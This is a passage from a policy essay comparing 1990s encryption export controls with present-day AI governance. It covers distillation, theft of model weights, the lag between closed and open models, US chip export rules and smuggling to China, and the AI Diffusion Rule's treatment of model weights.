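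Encryption had no equivalent problem, because cryptographers design a cipher so that its outputs reveal nothing useful about the key, however many an eavesdropper collects. A language model is valuable because its answers contain what it has learned, and its provider has to show those answers to paying customers. The provider can limit requests, close suspicious accounts and hide the model's intermediate reasoning, but each of these measures only slows copying and also makes the service less useful to honest customers. Distillation requires access to the model, however, so outsiders can't distill a developer's newest model while it is kept inside the company.

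### Theft of the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training and gets the original model instead of an approximation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, catalogues 38 ways to attack a developer, from bribing employees to exploiting software flaws. It describes five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand most operations by the most capable states. Its recommendations include keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems, letting fewer people access them, and using "confidential computing", which protects the weights even while chips are processing them.

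The size of a model's weights file can make it harder to steal, while hardly hindering an authorised user. If a company let only one megabit per second leave the system that holds a file as large as Kimi K3's, copying it out would take 144 days. The text that customers receive needs little bandwidth by comparison. Anthropic limits outgoing traffic for this purpose. Such limits do not stop an employee who walks out with a hard drive, which explains RAND's concern with insiders. An encryption algorithm could not have been protected this way, because it fits on a sheet of paper.

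The security engineer Alec Muffett considers trying to secure model weights futile. In *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, he compares weights to cryptography, copyrighted music and films, and the source code of AT&T's Unix operating system, all of which people once tried to control. Universities needed the Unix code for research, so AT&T supplied it under strict legal terms, but programmers largely ignored the terms and passed copies around. Muffett calls RAND's list "great infosec policy" but expects it to fail for anything as important as a frontier model. He also notes that hobbyists were running a model with 671 billion weights on $1,500 computers less than two years after a big company's model first leaked.

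His examples work against the conclusion because in each one the owner had already handed out copies. AT&T gave the Unix code to universities, record companies sold CDs to the public, and Meta gave LLaMA, the leaked model he mentions, to outside researchers. The provider of a hosted model doesn't hand out copies, so a thief has to break in or recruit an insider.

The history of Unix is also less one-sided than Muffett suggests. By his own dates, the restrictions lasted from about 1975 to 1995, and Linux, a free system that volunteers had written independently, ended them. For a security agency, keeping a dangerous capability out of general use for twenty years would be a success. The lesson that applies best to AI is that a competent rival can make a secret worthless without stealing it. Muffett's advice to give technology away and outpace competitors is about winning a market, and a company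 could follow it successfully while making a dangerous capability available to everyone.

Theft can't be given a yearly rate, as improvement in algorithms can. Successful thefts are rare, and both the thief and the victim may want to hide them, so a count of known cases would be a poor measure of the risk. Planners have to allow for the possibility that a theft could suddenly end scarcity, in addition to its gradual decline from other causes.

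### The lag between closed and open models

The lag between closed and open-weight models reflects the combined effect of better algorithms, distillation and whatever has leaked. Researchers measure it by picking a score that a closed model has reached and counting the months until an open-weight model matches it. Epoch AI found a four-month lag for the first half of 2026. At the pace Ho and colleagues measured, that amounts to 0.18 units of ability, which a developer could make up with about three times as much effective compute.

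A follower that stays four months behind the leader falls further behind in ability when the leader starts improving faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

Researchers also measure the lag from the day a closed model goes on sale, when its developer may already have a better one that it hasn't released. Anthropic's strongest released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 on the company's index of ability, and a model it was using internally in November 2026 scored 186.3, according to 机器之心. The public lag therefore understates how far outsiders are behind the leading companies.

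For encryption, the comparable lag was close to zero. GCHQ had a four-year head start with RSA, but it ended once academics published the method, and a hobbyist's program could then be as strong as any company's. Encryption also reaches a point where it is good enough. A user with a sound cipher and a 128-bit key gains almost nothing from a longer key, so those who caught up with the leaders stayed caught up. AI models in general have not reached such a point, so a lead can last even though each capability gets cheaper.

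A four-month delay is useful only if defenders can use the time to prepare. Programmers can repair many software flaws in four months if they have the better model first. But Amodei expects defences against an engineered virus to take years even in the best case, so a four-month lead would be far too short.

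## Chips as a control point that encryption lacked

A rival needs a large number of specialised chips to train its own model or distil someone else's. By contrast, the encryption program PGP ran on the home computers of 1991, so governments could have denied people the physical means to encrypt only by denying them computers. The Clipper chip was hardware, but anyone who distrusted it could use software instead.

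In those years it was code-breakers who needed unusual hardware, because each bit added to a key doubled the eavesdropper's work but required almost no extra computation from the key's owner. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation spent a little under $250,000 on a machine that tried 56-bit keys in turn, and it found the right one in 56 hours. Like the code-breakers, developers of frontier AI need computation in bulk, and they have to buy it from the few companies that can supply it.

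### Four properties

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for regulating AI through its hardware. Two of its 19 authors, Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, had led the 2018 report that warned governments against resorting to the old encryption controls. The 2024 paper cites the failure to restrict RSA as an example of how hard algorithms are to govern, and argues that chips differ in four ways.

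Large clusters of AI chips are detectable because they use so much power. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 chips needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Only about 140 data centres worldwide were thought to have a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. However, an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside a factory, and an inspector who found it still wouldn't know what was running in it.

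Chips are excludable, since whoever holds a chip can disconnect an unwelcome user. A chip that is busy with one person's work also can't do another's, whereas two people can use the same algorithm at once.

Chips are quantifiable too. US rules score them by "total processing performance", or TPP:

TPP = *T* × *b*

*T* is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, and *b* is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but its TPP is the same, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting the speed at a different precision.

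The last property is that few companies make them.

### From lithography to the data centre

The chain starts in the Netherlands with ASML, the only maker of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on silicon. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make most of the world's advanced AI chips. In 2020 it had about 90 per cent of the market for making other companies' most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest.

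Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made by stacking memory chips. Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, are leading suppliers. A packaging plant mounts the memory beside the processor on a densely wired silicon base. A separate company, usually Nvidia, designs the processor. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors when Sastry and colleagues wrote. A handful of cloud companies buy a large share of the output and rent it to others. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in the United States and 15 per cent in China as of early 2025.

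A government trying to stop the spread of an encryption program would have had to restrict every programmer who could write one, while a rule on AI chips can work by restricting ASML, TSMC and Nvidia. Only Nvidia is American. The United States claims authority over ASML's and TSMC's products that depend on American technology, but it needs the Dutch and Taiwanese governments to accept that claim.

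### Four years of rules

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced a licence requirement for sales of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with its neighbours, so Nvidia slowed the links and went on selling. One of the altered chips was the H800, on which DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed the gap a year later with a main limit of 4,800 TPP, whatever the speed of the links. (The bureau is the former Bureau of Export Administration, which licensed encryption, under a new name.)

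The 2023 rules also required licences for the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that officials restated this requirement in May 2026 because exporters were no longer sure of it. A December 2024 rule in the Federal Register added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to the controls.

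Since then the US has both tightened and loosened its controls. In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In April 2025 officials blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for Chinese customers, and in August they let sales resume. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) went further in January by opening the way for sales of the H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more memory. In July the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there access to advanced chips without a licence.

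Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the latest tightening, a rule that took effect on 19 November and addresses Chinese companies that rent chips abroad instead of importing them. Exporters now need a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 760 H100 or H200 chips. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need a licence, because officials suspected that chips were being diverted through those countries.

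Applications to sell chips to China itself are reviewed case by case if the chips are below 21,000 TPP and a set memory speed. The exporter must show that American customers won't have to wait, ship no more than half as many chips to China as to American users, and have an independent American laboratory test the chips. Applications for chips above either limit face a presumption of denial, as do all sales to Chinese companies' operations in third countries.

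Even so, few H200s have reached China, mainly because the Chinese government has withheld import approval. About 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had each received around 10,000, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and has now stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not give a reason for stopping.

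### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Each Huawei chip does much less work than an Nvidia chip, so researchers convert both totals into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same processing performance. On that scale, Huawei will make about 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei's output will be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have about two-thirds of the processing performance of all the chips Huawei will make in 2026.

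Memory is the tightest constraint. Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled high-bandwidth memory from South Korea, and a teardown of its best chip of 2025 found processor dies from TSMC as well. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Its partner SMIC also can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it fits about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC does. The output forecasts rely on incomplete data, but even the high end of Epoch AI's range for 2026 is only 6 per cent of Nvidia's output.

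Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined a Huawei complex in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They bought satellite photographs and counted and measured the cooling units on the roofs. From this they worked out how much heat the buildings could shed, and so how much power the computers could draw. Blurred fan blades and a plume of vapour showed which buildings were running. Using sales records to judge which chips Huawei would have installed, they estimated that the site had about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 chips of an older type.

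That makes 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much capacity as Horinger. Only two other Chinese sites that the researchers reviewed seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. We can infer little about national totals from comparing two sites, since a country can spread its chips over many medium-sized buildings. But chips are detectable in practice, since two researchers with commercial photographs could estimate the capacity of a foreign data centre to within about a factor of two.

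### Smuggling and renting

Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips that were never licensed for export to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared the two countries' customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China. Such mismatches can have innocent causes, but smugglers have a reason to keep their goods out of the exporting country's records. If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, the missing $3.2 billion would pay for 80,000 chips, or about as much computing power as Horinger has.

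Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. One Singapore company, Megaspeed, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. Nvidia plays down smuggling, calling it "a drop in the bucket" when restricted B300 chips turned up in the network of state-owned China Telecom (Tom's Hardware, *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*).

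Smuggling breaks the rules, but the rules before November 2026 did not clearly forbid Chinese companies from renting chips in Malaysia. The bureau now says some of those rentals were already illegal, but Morrison Foerster considers that open to dispute. The new rule may remove a large part of China's supply if officials enforce it, but it is too recent for anyone to know. An obvious weakness is that the 12-million limit applies to one data centre or a linked group. A company could rent just under that amount from each of several unconnected providers, although it would struggle to use them all for one training run.

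### Do the controls slow China?

Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for export controls in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected the most powerful systems to need millions of chips and thought that only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting them. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from a hawkish Washington research institute, adds that controls are meant to delay China rather than block every chip. On this view, a black market is evidence that the rules work, since buyers would not pay smugglers' markups for chips they could buy openly. Smuggled chips also arrive in small, mixed batches, while a training run needs thousands of matching chips for weeks.

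Prices partly support this. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. But the Chinese government's own import limits must have contributed to the increase. Megaspeed's large, regular purchases also make the point about small batches harder to defend.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips alone will largely fail, because smuggling is widespread and developers now improve their models through better algorithms as well as more hardware. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a strong model for far less money than its American competitors. But DeepSeek trained on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule, so its success is stronger evidence that the limit was badly drawn than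 that having a limit is futile. The paper's complaint that allies can't plan around a policy that changes every few months is more convincing.

The longest record of such controls comes from the Cold War. From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan ran the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now* draws three lessons from CoCom: the list of controlled goods kept growing, forbidden goods still reached the bloc, and enforcement caused conflict among the allies. In the best-known breach, a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union milling machines for making quieter submarine propellers.

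CoCom's controls were of some use. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated that the controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. He was judging his own programme, and the CIA found soon afterwards that the Soviets had caught up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. *Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes much of the gap to the Soviet economy, which could not absorb the technology it obtained. Chinese companies can, so similar controls may delay them less. The list of countries has continued to grow, with five added in November.

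Critics also fear that controls will end China's need for American chips sooner. FDD replies that the Chinese state has subsidised its chipmakers since 2014, well before the controls. That is true, but private customers had little reason to buy from Huawei while Nvidia's supply was dependable. Chinese programmers find the software for domestic chips unreliable, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that they will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them. Yet even DeepSeek now reportedly plans a cluster of at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*, 2026), half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

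The controls have probably sped up substitution, but the Chinese government's treatment of the H200 suggests that lifting them now would do little to reverse it. FDD predicted in 2025 that Chinese officials would treat access to American chips as temporary and keep favouring domestic ones, and the stock in Hong Kong supports this.

By the formula from Ho and colleagues, each halving of a developer's training compute delays it by roughly two and a half months. A fivefold disadvantage, the ratio between American and Chinese capacity in early 2025, means a delay of about six months, and a 25-fold disadvantage means about a year. The actual delay may be longer, since a company short of chips also runs fewer experiments and finds fewer better methods. Distillation, by contrast, shortens the delay.

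A country with a fifth of the chips can run a fifth as many copies of the same model, whether they are answering customers or doing research. Chip controls may therefore matter more for how widely China can use AI than for how good its best model is. If so, the loosening of controls that the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns against would be serious, because three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

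### The computer limits of the 1990s

While the bureau was licensing encryption by key length, it was also licensing computers by speed, because officials worried that foreign governments would use fast machines to design nuclear weapons and break codes. It measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In October 1995 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies could buy any computer, and embargoed states could buy almost none. In the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Israel, civilian buyers needed a licence for computers above 7,000 MTOPS, and military buyers needed one above 2,000.

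Ordinary machines soon reached these speeds. Manufacturers built servers from the same processors they used in desktop computers, and a buyer could start with a small machine and add processors later. In 1997, after an American company sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, Congress made exporters give notice before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. Two years later, Apple ran a television advertisement in which tanks surrounded its new Power Mac G4, a desktop computer fast enough to fall under the controls.

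The Clinton administration kept raising the civilian limit, and George W. Bush's administration raised it again in 2002.

| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers in the third tier (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit grew 27-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every 16 months. Officials were following the market, since requiring a licence for something that shops sell by the thousand wastes time. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found a more basic flaw, which was that the rules judged each computer on its own, though a buyer could link many small ones to get the power of a large one.

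### Whether AI chips will go the same way

A consumer product has already exceeded the AI limit. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for computer games, has a TPP of about 5,300, so the October 2023 rule covered it. Nvidia released a slightly slower version for China within months.

Buyers can also compensate for weaker chips by buying more of them. AsiaOne reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, which comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. If each card were rated just under 4,800 TPP, three million would match the processing power of about 900,000 H100s, slightly more than Huawei's output for 2026. They would be much less useful for training, because such cards lack the fast links that let thousands of chips work together.

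Chinese chips have also passed the limit. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, or roughly 12,000 TPP, which is two and a half times the 2023 limit. By the reasoning of the 1990s, officials should already have raised the limit, because the buyer can make what they are withholding, but that reasoning applied to goods in plentiful supply. A Russian laboratory in 1999 could buy as many desktop computers as it could pay for, from dozens of manufacturers. Chinese companies can't get nearly as many 910Cs as they want, so they are now limited more by the number of chips than by the quality of each one. The November 2026 rule reflects this by adding up all the chips that serve Chinese customers in linked data centres, which the old computer rules never did.

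The January 2026 change also looks like one of the old increases, since it raised the threshold for possible approval from 4,800 to 21,000 TPP, but it had a different cause. The H200 was still better than any chip made in China, and President Trump agreed to the sales after a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia.

Whether the limits go out of date depends largely on what they are meant to prevent. Designing nuclear weapons took a fixed amount of computation, and American physicists had designed most of their country's arsenal on machines slower than a good desktop of the late 1990s. Once ordinary computers were that fast, limits on faster ones could no longer prevent weapons design. A dangerous AI capability also requires a certain amount of computation, but that amount falls each year as algorithms improve, so a chip limit aimed at one capability should go out of date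 even faster than the MTOPS limits did.

A limit that aims to preserve a lead can last longer if officials raise it as the frontier moves. The capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, more than twice as fast as the MTOPS limit rose. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Horinger site will grow to about 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. If the capacity of the world's largest site kept doubling at the same pace, it would grow more than fourfold over that period. A second supply chain with enough volume would end this kind of control, but Epoch AI does not expect Huawei to close the gap before 2030.

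### Running models that already exist

A chip limit low enough to prevent frontier training still lets a customer run many copies of a finished model. The November rule allows a Chinese customer about 760 H100s without a licence. At 35 per cent of their peak speed, these chips would need 12 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. With Hyperstack's set-up of 32 chips per copy, they could hold 23 copies of Kimi K3 and serve over a thousand requests at once.

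Sastry and colleagues accept this limitation. A single copy of a model needs so few chips that nobody can reliably find the computers it runs on, and engineers can often compress the model to run on less hardware. They conclude that governments have to act while a model is in training, because rules on its later use would come too late for the worst dangers. Governments can no longer do this for a model whose weights are already public.

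Huawei's weaknesses also matter less for running models. When a model generates text, memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed, because the chip must read the weights repeatedly. By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's Ascend 950DT offers about as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300, assuming the Ascend is priced at $20,000. Chinese officials reportedly want companies to save their imported chips for training and use domestic ones to run models.

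Chips still limit the scale of use. Most of the world's AI computing is used to run models, and a company with a hundred million users or a government that wants to run a million AI agents needs whole data centres. But a criminal group that wants one copy of Kimi K3 needs only four rented servers, and no chip export rule was written with such a small customer in mind.

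## Export rules for encryption and for model weights

Chip rules cannot stop foreign users from running a model once they have its weights. A government that wants to keep a particular model within its borders has to control the weights themselves, and in January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security wrote a rule to do so. The rule put weights on the same Commerce Department list as encryption software. The encryption rules had gone through three versions by 2000, which differed most in how they treated code that was already public.

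### Encryption as a munition

Until the end of 1996, the State Department licensed encryption exports under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. Category XIII of the munitions list covered devices and software that could keep information secret. It excluded products that used cryptography for narrower purposes, such as cash machines, password checks and pay-television decoders. The State Department would release mass-market software to the Commerce Department's more lenient list if it used one of two RSA Data Security ciphers, RC2 or RC4, with keys of 40 bits or fewer. The review took as little as a week. The 40-bit limit was an administrative practice, and the munitions list mentioned no key length.

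Under the same regulations, disclosing controlled technical data to a foreign person inside the United States, even in conversation, counted as an export and required a licence. Data in the public domain, such as the contents of a library book, were exempt. But the munitions list named cryptographic software alongside cipher machines, and officials held that the exemption did not cover software on the list.

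In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer at Qualcomm, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several ciphers. Officials replied that the book was in the public domain and outside their authority. Karn then asked about a floppy disk holding the same code, and in May they classified the disk as a munition. They reasoned that storing each cipher in its own file, ready to compile, made the code more useful than it was in print. Karn objected that only the medium differed, since anyone could type in the listings or scan them. He sued, and in March 1996 a federal judge in Washington dismissed the case, holding among other things that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the government puts on the munitions list.

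Treating the book and the disk differently did little for security, because a foreign reader could type in the printed code in a few days. It did have a legal logic, since officials regarded the book as information and the disk as a working component. This problem does not arise with large models, whose weights are too numerous to print and retype. At one character per weight and 3,000 characters a page, Kimi K3's weights would fill more than 900 million pages. Even a small add-on of 4.2 million numbers would fill about 5,600 pages, at four characters per number because it stores them more precisely.

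### The Commerce Department's two versions

The Commerce Control List gives every item a code. Encryption software got the code 5D002, in which 5 stands for telecommunications and information security and D for software. Encryption devices got 5A002 and technical know-how 5E002. Under the December 1996 rule, companies could freely export mass-market programs with 40-bit keys after a single review. They could also export 56-bit products for two years, but had to show progress on key recovery every six months. Most stronger products without key recovery still needed a licence, and officials decided those applications case by case.

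The Commerce Department does not normally control published software, but the 1996 rule made an exception for encryption. Printed source code remained exempt, although the Bureau of Industry and Security reserved the right to control print that a machine could easily scan. The same code in electronic form needed a licence, and posting it on a website counted as an export unless the site took precautions against foreign downloads. According to a note still in the regulations, which the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reprints, officials control encryption software "because of its functional capacity, and not because of any informational value".

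An order President Clinton signed that November also blocked the exporters' best argument. Companies had complained for years that foreign customers could buy equally strong products elsewhere. The order declared that exports could harm national security even when such products were available abroad, and that the facts about foreign supply were too sensitive for a court to examine.

Giving encryption software to a foreign student in the United States no longer counted as an export, but sharing the underlying technology still could. An American who helped a foreign developer build an encryption product abroad might need a licence even if the algorithm was public.

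The January 2000 rules kept the list but removed most of its effect. Anyone could post source code without a review, provided they sent the bureau the web address or a copy and charged no royalty on products that others built with it. They did not have to check who downloaded it. Foreign nationals could work on encryption for American companies in the United States without a licence. In 2021 the bureau dropped the notice requirement, except for code that uses non-standard cryptography. Symmetric ciphers (those where both sides share a key) still fall under the list's encryption entries if their keys are longer than the old figure of 56 bits, but for most products this now means only paperwork.

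### What the weights rule covered

While officials were considering controls on AI models in 2024, CEPA, a Washington research institute, described the main doubts about them. Western export controls were failing to keep chips out of Russian missiles, and software looked even harder to control. The Center for Data Innovation, another research group, cited the encryption rules as a warning. Officials also had to decide whether to control open or closed models, and whether to measure models by their computation or their ability.

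The 2025 framework, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created a new entry, 4E091, for the weights of any unpublished model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Fine-tuning and other later training counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not. This arguably excluded the potentially large amount of computation another model uses to write training examples.

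Whether a company could send such weights abroad depended on the destination and on where the recipient had its headquarters. The rule sorted countries into three groups:

- The United States and 18 partners, among them Britain, Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could receive the weights without a licence if they met set security conditions, and could store them in most other countries.
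- Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, together with Macau. Officials would presume that an application should fail.
- Everyone else, including India, Poland and Brazil. Buyers there could get advanced chips up to a national quota, but for weights officials would again presume denial.

*BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, describes the middle group as having a presumption of approval, which was true for chips within the quota but not for weights. For weights, an Indian company was in the same position as a Chinese one, although an American company could keep its own weights in an Indian data centre.

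The bureau said it was stricter with weights than with chips because a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent use of everything the model can do, and because ordinary computers can copy and send the file. Officials had feared the same ease of copying with encryption, but they had no comparable way to reach foreign products, since a Swiss company could write a strong cipher without any American input. The AI Diffusion Rule claimed authority over foreign models trained on chips subject to US export rules, which in practice covered nearly every developer outside China and some inside it.

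Customers abroad could still use even the most powerful models. The rule regulated where the weights were stored, and the bureau said the rule placed no new limits on access through apps or programming interfaces. The order Anthropic received in June 2026 instead restricted access to models whose weights had stayed on the company's servers.

| | Encryption, December 1996 | Encryption, January 2000 | Model weights, January 2025 |
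|---|---|---|---|
| Item controlled | Devices, software and technology for keeping information secret | The same | Weights of closed models |
| Threshold | 40 bits, or 56 bits with a promise of key recovery | No upper limit for private customers in most countries | 10²⁶ operations, or the level of the best published model if that is higher |
| Published items | Print free; electronic code needed a licence | Source code free once the bureau had notice | Free, with no notice |
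| Foreign nationals inside the United States | Free to receive software, but not always technology | No licence to work on encryption for American companies | No licence for employees of companies based in the United States or the 18 partners |
| Licence exceptions | Key-recovery products; 56-bit products for two years | Most products, after one technical review | Companies based in the United States or the 18 partners, under security conditions |

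Restrictions on foreign nationals matter more for AI than they did for encryption, because a large share of the researchers at American AI companies are foreign citizens. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a Chinese engineer employed by an American developer work with the weights. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the June 2026 order made no exception for foreign nationals living in the United States.

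### Measuring a key and measuring a model

The government cared about how hard a message would be to read, and key length measures that. The machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation built in 1998 tested about 90 billion keys per second. It would have needed 12 seconds to try every 40-bit key, about nine days for every 56-bit key, and around 10²⁰ years for every 128-bit key. An official deciding whether the NSA could read a product's traffic could start with the key length given in the product's manual.

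Even key length gives only an upper limit on a cipher's strength. A product with a 40-bit key is always weak, but one with a long key may be weak too, because a badly designed cipher can have a short cut that breaks it. Public-key systems need much longer keys for the same strength, so the rules gave them a separate limit of 512 bits.

Officials fear that a model could help someone build a weapon. The number of training operations is a rough guide to a model's general ability, which is in turn a rough guide to that danger. Either estimate can be too high or too low. One developer may get a much more capable model from 10²⁶ operations than another, and two equally capable models may differ greatly in the information they can provide about viruses or software flaws. The bureau called computation a "reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures as they appeared.

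Enforcement would also have been harder. A licensing officer could check a key length by examining the product, but a model's weights contain no record of how many operations were used to train it. Officials would have had to rely on the developer's logs or estimate the number from the size of the model and its training data.

Computation does have practical advantages over tests of ability. Developers set a budget of operations before they start training, so a company would have known months ahead whether its next model would need a licence. It can test the model's abilities only after some training. A law based on such tests would also have to specify which ones to use, and developers could train for them.

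Technical progress makes limits on key length too strict and limits on training operations too loose. Faster computers made 40-bit keys useless to customers, who then pressed the government to raise the limit. Better training methods let developers build capable models while staying under a fixed limit on operations. According to Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so 4E091 would not have covered them.

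### How giving a model away frees it

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that the exclusion for published information exists because controlling information that everyone can get would be futile and would obstruct research. The Commerce Department considers an item published when the public can get it without restrictions on distributing it further, so weights under a licence that forbids redistribution might not qualify.

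The AI Diffusion Rule applied this exclusion to weights. An American company that had trained a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would have needed a licence to send the weights to one customer in India, and officials expected to refuse it. The company would have needed no licence to post the same weights online for everyone in India, China and Iran. This is the reverse of what the reasoning of 1996 implies. Nobody reads weights for information, so their value is almost purely functional, yet they received the exemption that officials had refused to encryption code until 2000.

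The exclusion also covered modified copies. A company could train a published model further with up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations (or more, once the best published models became large enough) and keep the result secret without making it subject to export controls.

A further clause freed closed models that were weaker than the best open one. If *M* is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published model, the real threshold was

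*T* = max(10²⁶, *M*)

The bureau argued that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free to download. This is sensible, and nearly the reverse of Clinton's order, which had dismissed foreign supply as a reason to lift export controls on encryption. But it meant that any developer in the world could end the American controls on a model by publishing one that matched it. If open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, as Epoch AI estimated for early 2026, a frontier closed model would have stayed under control for about that long.

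The bureau defended the exclusion mainly by pointing to the state of open models in January 2025. It knew of no open-weight model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged open models to be weaker than the best closed ones. It also saw benefits in open models: small research groups could study safety, small companies could build products such as translation tools, and outsiders could look for risks. Under those conditions the exclusion had little downside. But it relied on companies keeping their most dangerous models closed for commercial reasons, since they had no legal duty to do so. High training costs make that more likely than it would have been for encryption, which Zimmermann could afford to give away. It is still far from certain, because Moonshot has given away a model that probably cost tens of millions of dollars to train. The bureau said it would keep watching open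 models and might act if the risks grew. Whether the Constitution would let it stop an American developer from publishing weights is a separate question.

Just Security argues that a model's answer to a user's prompt doesn't count as published merely because the model is available to the public, since the answer goes to only one person. The Law Reform Institute, a policy group, asked models from four American developers about items on the munitions list. Every model produced information in at least one category that probably needed a State Department licence, although nobody built the items to check whether the answers were right. Encryption rules didn't raise this problem, because sending an encrypted message abroad was never an export of cryptography. An AI company that keeps its weights at home may still be exporting controlled know-how once in every few thousand answers, and neither department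 has explained how it should comply.

### The rescission and what is left

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Kharon, a trade-risk analysis company, quotes the Commerce Department's complaints that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and had insulted dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". The second complaint was about the rule's country groups, which mattered mostly to chip buyers.

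GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditors, concluded a year after the announcement that the rule had not been repealed and was still legally in effect. It noted that one version of the press release said the department had "announced" a rescission and another that it had "initiated" one. The law firm Pillsbury warned that the government has five years to pursue violations of the export control law, so companies that relied on the press release were taking some risk.

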